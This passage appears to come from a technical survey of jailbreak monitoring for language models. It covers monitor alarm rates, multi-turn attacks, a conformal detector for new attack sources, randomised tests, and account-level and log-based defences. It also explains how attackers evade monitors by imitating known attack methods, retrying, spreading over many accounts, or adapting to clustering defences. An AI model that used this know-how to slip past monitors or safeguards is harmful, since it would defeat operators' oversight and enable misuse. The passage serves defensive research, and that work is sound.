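The monitor raised an alarm in 12.1 percent of the conversations that ended in a jailbreak and in 15.1 percent of the rest. Pratap and colleagues call the second figure a false-positive rate, but the conversations without a jailbreak appear to include failed attacks, where an alarm would be correct. The false-positive rate for ordinary users could therefore be quite different. The 2,220 jailbreaks that the monitor missed are clearer evidence that it failed.

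The audit tested one version of the monitor. The original study reported a 93 percent success rate on another benchmark but didn't specify how to add up the evidence. Half of the audit's runs also scored turns by keywords, a method that easily misses rephrased requests, and the results don't separate these runs from those that used a language model.

Pratap and colleagues recommend that operators write down what a defence assumes about attacks and test that assumption with at least one kind of multi-turn attack before relying on it. In their study, four of the six models refused all 100 single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against those four in 5 to 76 percent of conversations. Such a test can show that an assumption is false, but passing it doesn't guarantee that the assumption will hold for attacks nobody has tried yet.

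### Detecting a new source of attacks

An operator can't collect examples of future attacks but can test whether current attacks resemble known ones. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests the null hypothesis that a stream of attack prompts comes from one of the known attack methods. This is a composite null, so the test rejects it only when the evidence is strong against every known method. Rejecting the null whenever one method fitted badly would cause constant false alarms, because prompts from one known method look unusual compared with the others.

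For each known method, the detector compares the model's activations on a new prompt with those on stored examples and computes a conformal p-value. It then averages −ln p over the last ten prompts. If a method produced those prompts, its average should be about 1. The detector raises an alarm if the smallest average, which belongs to the best-fitting method, stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. In one experiment the threshold was 2.386, which the average would just exceed if all ten p-values were 0.09.

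Qian and colleagues tested a detector on eleven attack methods, treating each in turn as unknown. The attacker switched to the unknown method halfway through a stream of 1,000 prompts. The detector flagged the switch in 45.8 percent of streams, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream flagged it in 64.8 percent. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method, and switches between known methods set off alarms in fewer than 1 percent of streams.

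Power depended on how far the new method was from the nearest known one. Across the eleven methods, this separation correlated with the detection rate at 0.98. The correlation is partly built in, because the separation is defined as the average evidence that the new prompts produce against the best-fitting known method, minus the alarm threshold. The result confirms how the detector works, but an operator can't measure the separation of an attack that hasn't happened yet. Qian and colleagues also prove that if a new method produces the same distribution of p-values as a known one, no detector based on those p-values can tell the two methods apart. This limits power, but the p-values remain valid.

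An attacker can therefore hide from the test by imitating a known method. This exposes the attacker to filters, which the operator can train on its existing examples of known methods. The test and the filters then complement each other, provided the filters are good at catching known attacks.

In a replay of stored attacks on Llama 2 7B, two existing guardrails alone stopped 39.7 and 30.4 percent of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding the detector that accumulates evidence raised these figures to 49.7 and 40.0 percent, assuming no escalated prompt receives a harmful answer. The detector escalated a further 11 to 16 percent of the prompts in the replayed streams. These streams contained only attack prompts. In live traffic, an operator would first have to separate attacks from ordinary requests, and could miss a new method entirely.

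### Making adaptation harder

An operator can keep the test secret or vary it at random. Suppose there are ten kinds of attack and the operator can check each request for only five. An attacker who knows which five can always use another kind. If the operator picks five at random for each request, they catch the attacker half the time. The false-alarm guarantee still holds if each version of the test is valid. Bates and colleagues derive a bound on the false-alarm rate that holds at every threshold at once, so an operator can vary the threshold, or tighten it during an attack, without losing control of false alarms.

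Randomisation can't add power that the tests lack. Janssen's bound also applies to randomised tests, so in the example with 1,024 dimensions, the power in the weakest dimension is still at most 10 percent. Attackers can also retry. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of being caught, an attacker who makes five attempts has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one through. The test also becomes less secret over time, because each refusal or answer gives the attacker information about it.

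Stronger monitors reduce the gap that attackers exploit. The theorem about fast external filters doesn't cover a probe on the model's activations, though attackers may find other ways to evade the probe. Monitors can also compare requests with one another. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that grouping similar queries stops known iterative attacks, but that adaptive attackers can evade this defence.

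A monitor can also abstain when it is unsure. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a defence from 2020 that considers every classification rule that fits its labelled examples. If all the rules classify a new input the same way, that classification must be correct, provided the true rule is among them. If any two disagree, the defence abstains. This guarantee holds for any input an attacker might choose, which is rare in detection. But with rules as flexible as neural networks, some pair will disagree about almost any prompt, so the defence would send nearly everything to a human reviewer.

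Even a weak detector can force attackers to use many accounts. Suppose each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of a flag that closes the account. The attacker succeeds before losing the account with probability 5/35, so one success takes about seven accounts. If the chance of a flag doubles, it takes 13. However, closing accounts after a single flag would also shut out many ordinary users, who send so many messages that even a low false-alarm rate would soon catch them. The operator would need several flags or a human review before closing an account. Some attackers can also obtain enough accounts to continue, as the model-copying campaign that Anthropic reported shows, and a jailbreak that works once can spread to people who did nothing to find it.

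An operator who can't block an attack may still find it later by investigating. Blocking requires a decision before the user sees the answer, and the attacker can adapt to whatever filter is running. The attacker can't change requests that are already logged, but the operator can keep improving the test used on them. An operator who learns of a new jailbreak in June can build and calibrate a detector for it, then search the logs back to January. The operator can also spend more computing time reviewing a suspicious request than the model spent answering it, and can use evidence from outside the logs.

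How much this helps depends on the harm. Someone copying a model needs many thousands of answers, so closing their accounts after a week can still prevent most of the damage. If a single answer is enough to help someone build a weapon, finding it in the logs a week later may be too late. For such harms, an operator may have to accept a much higher false-alarm rate.
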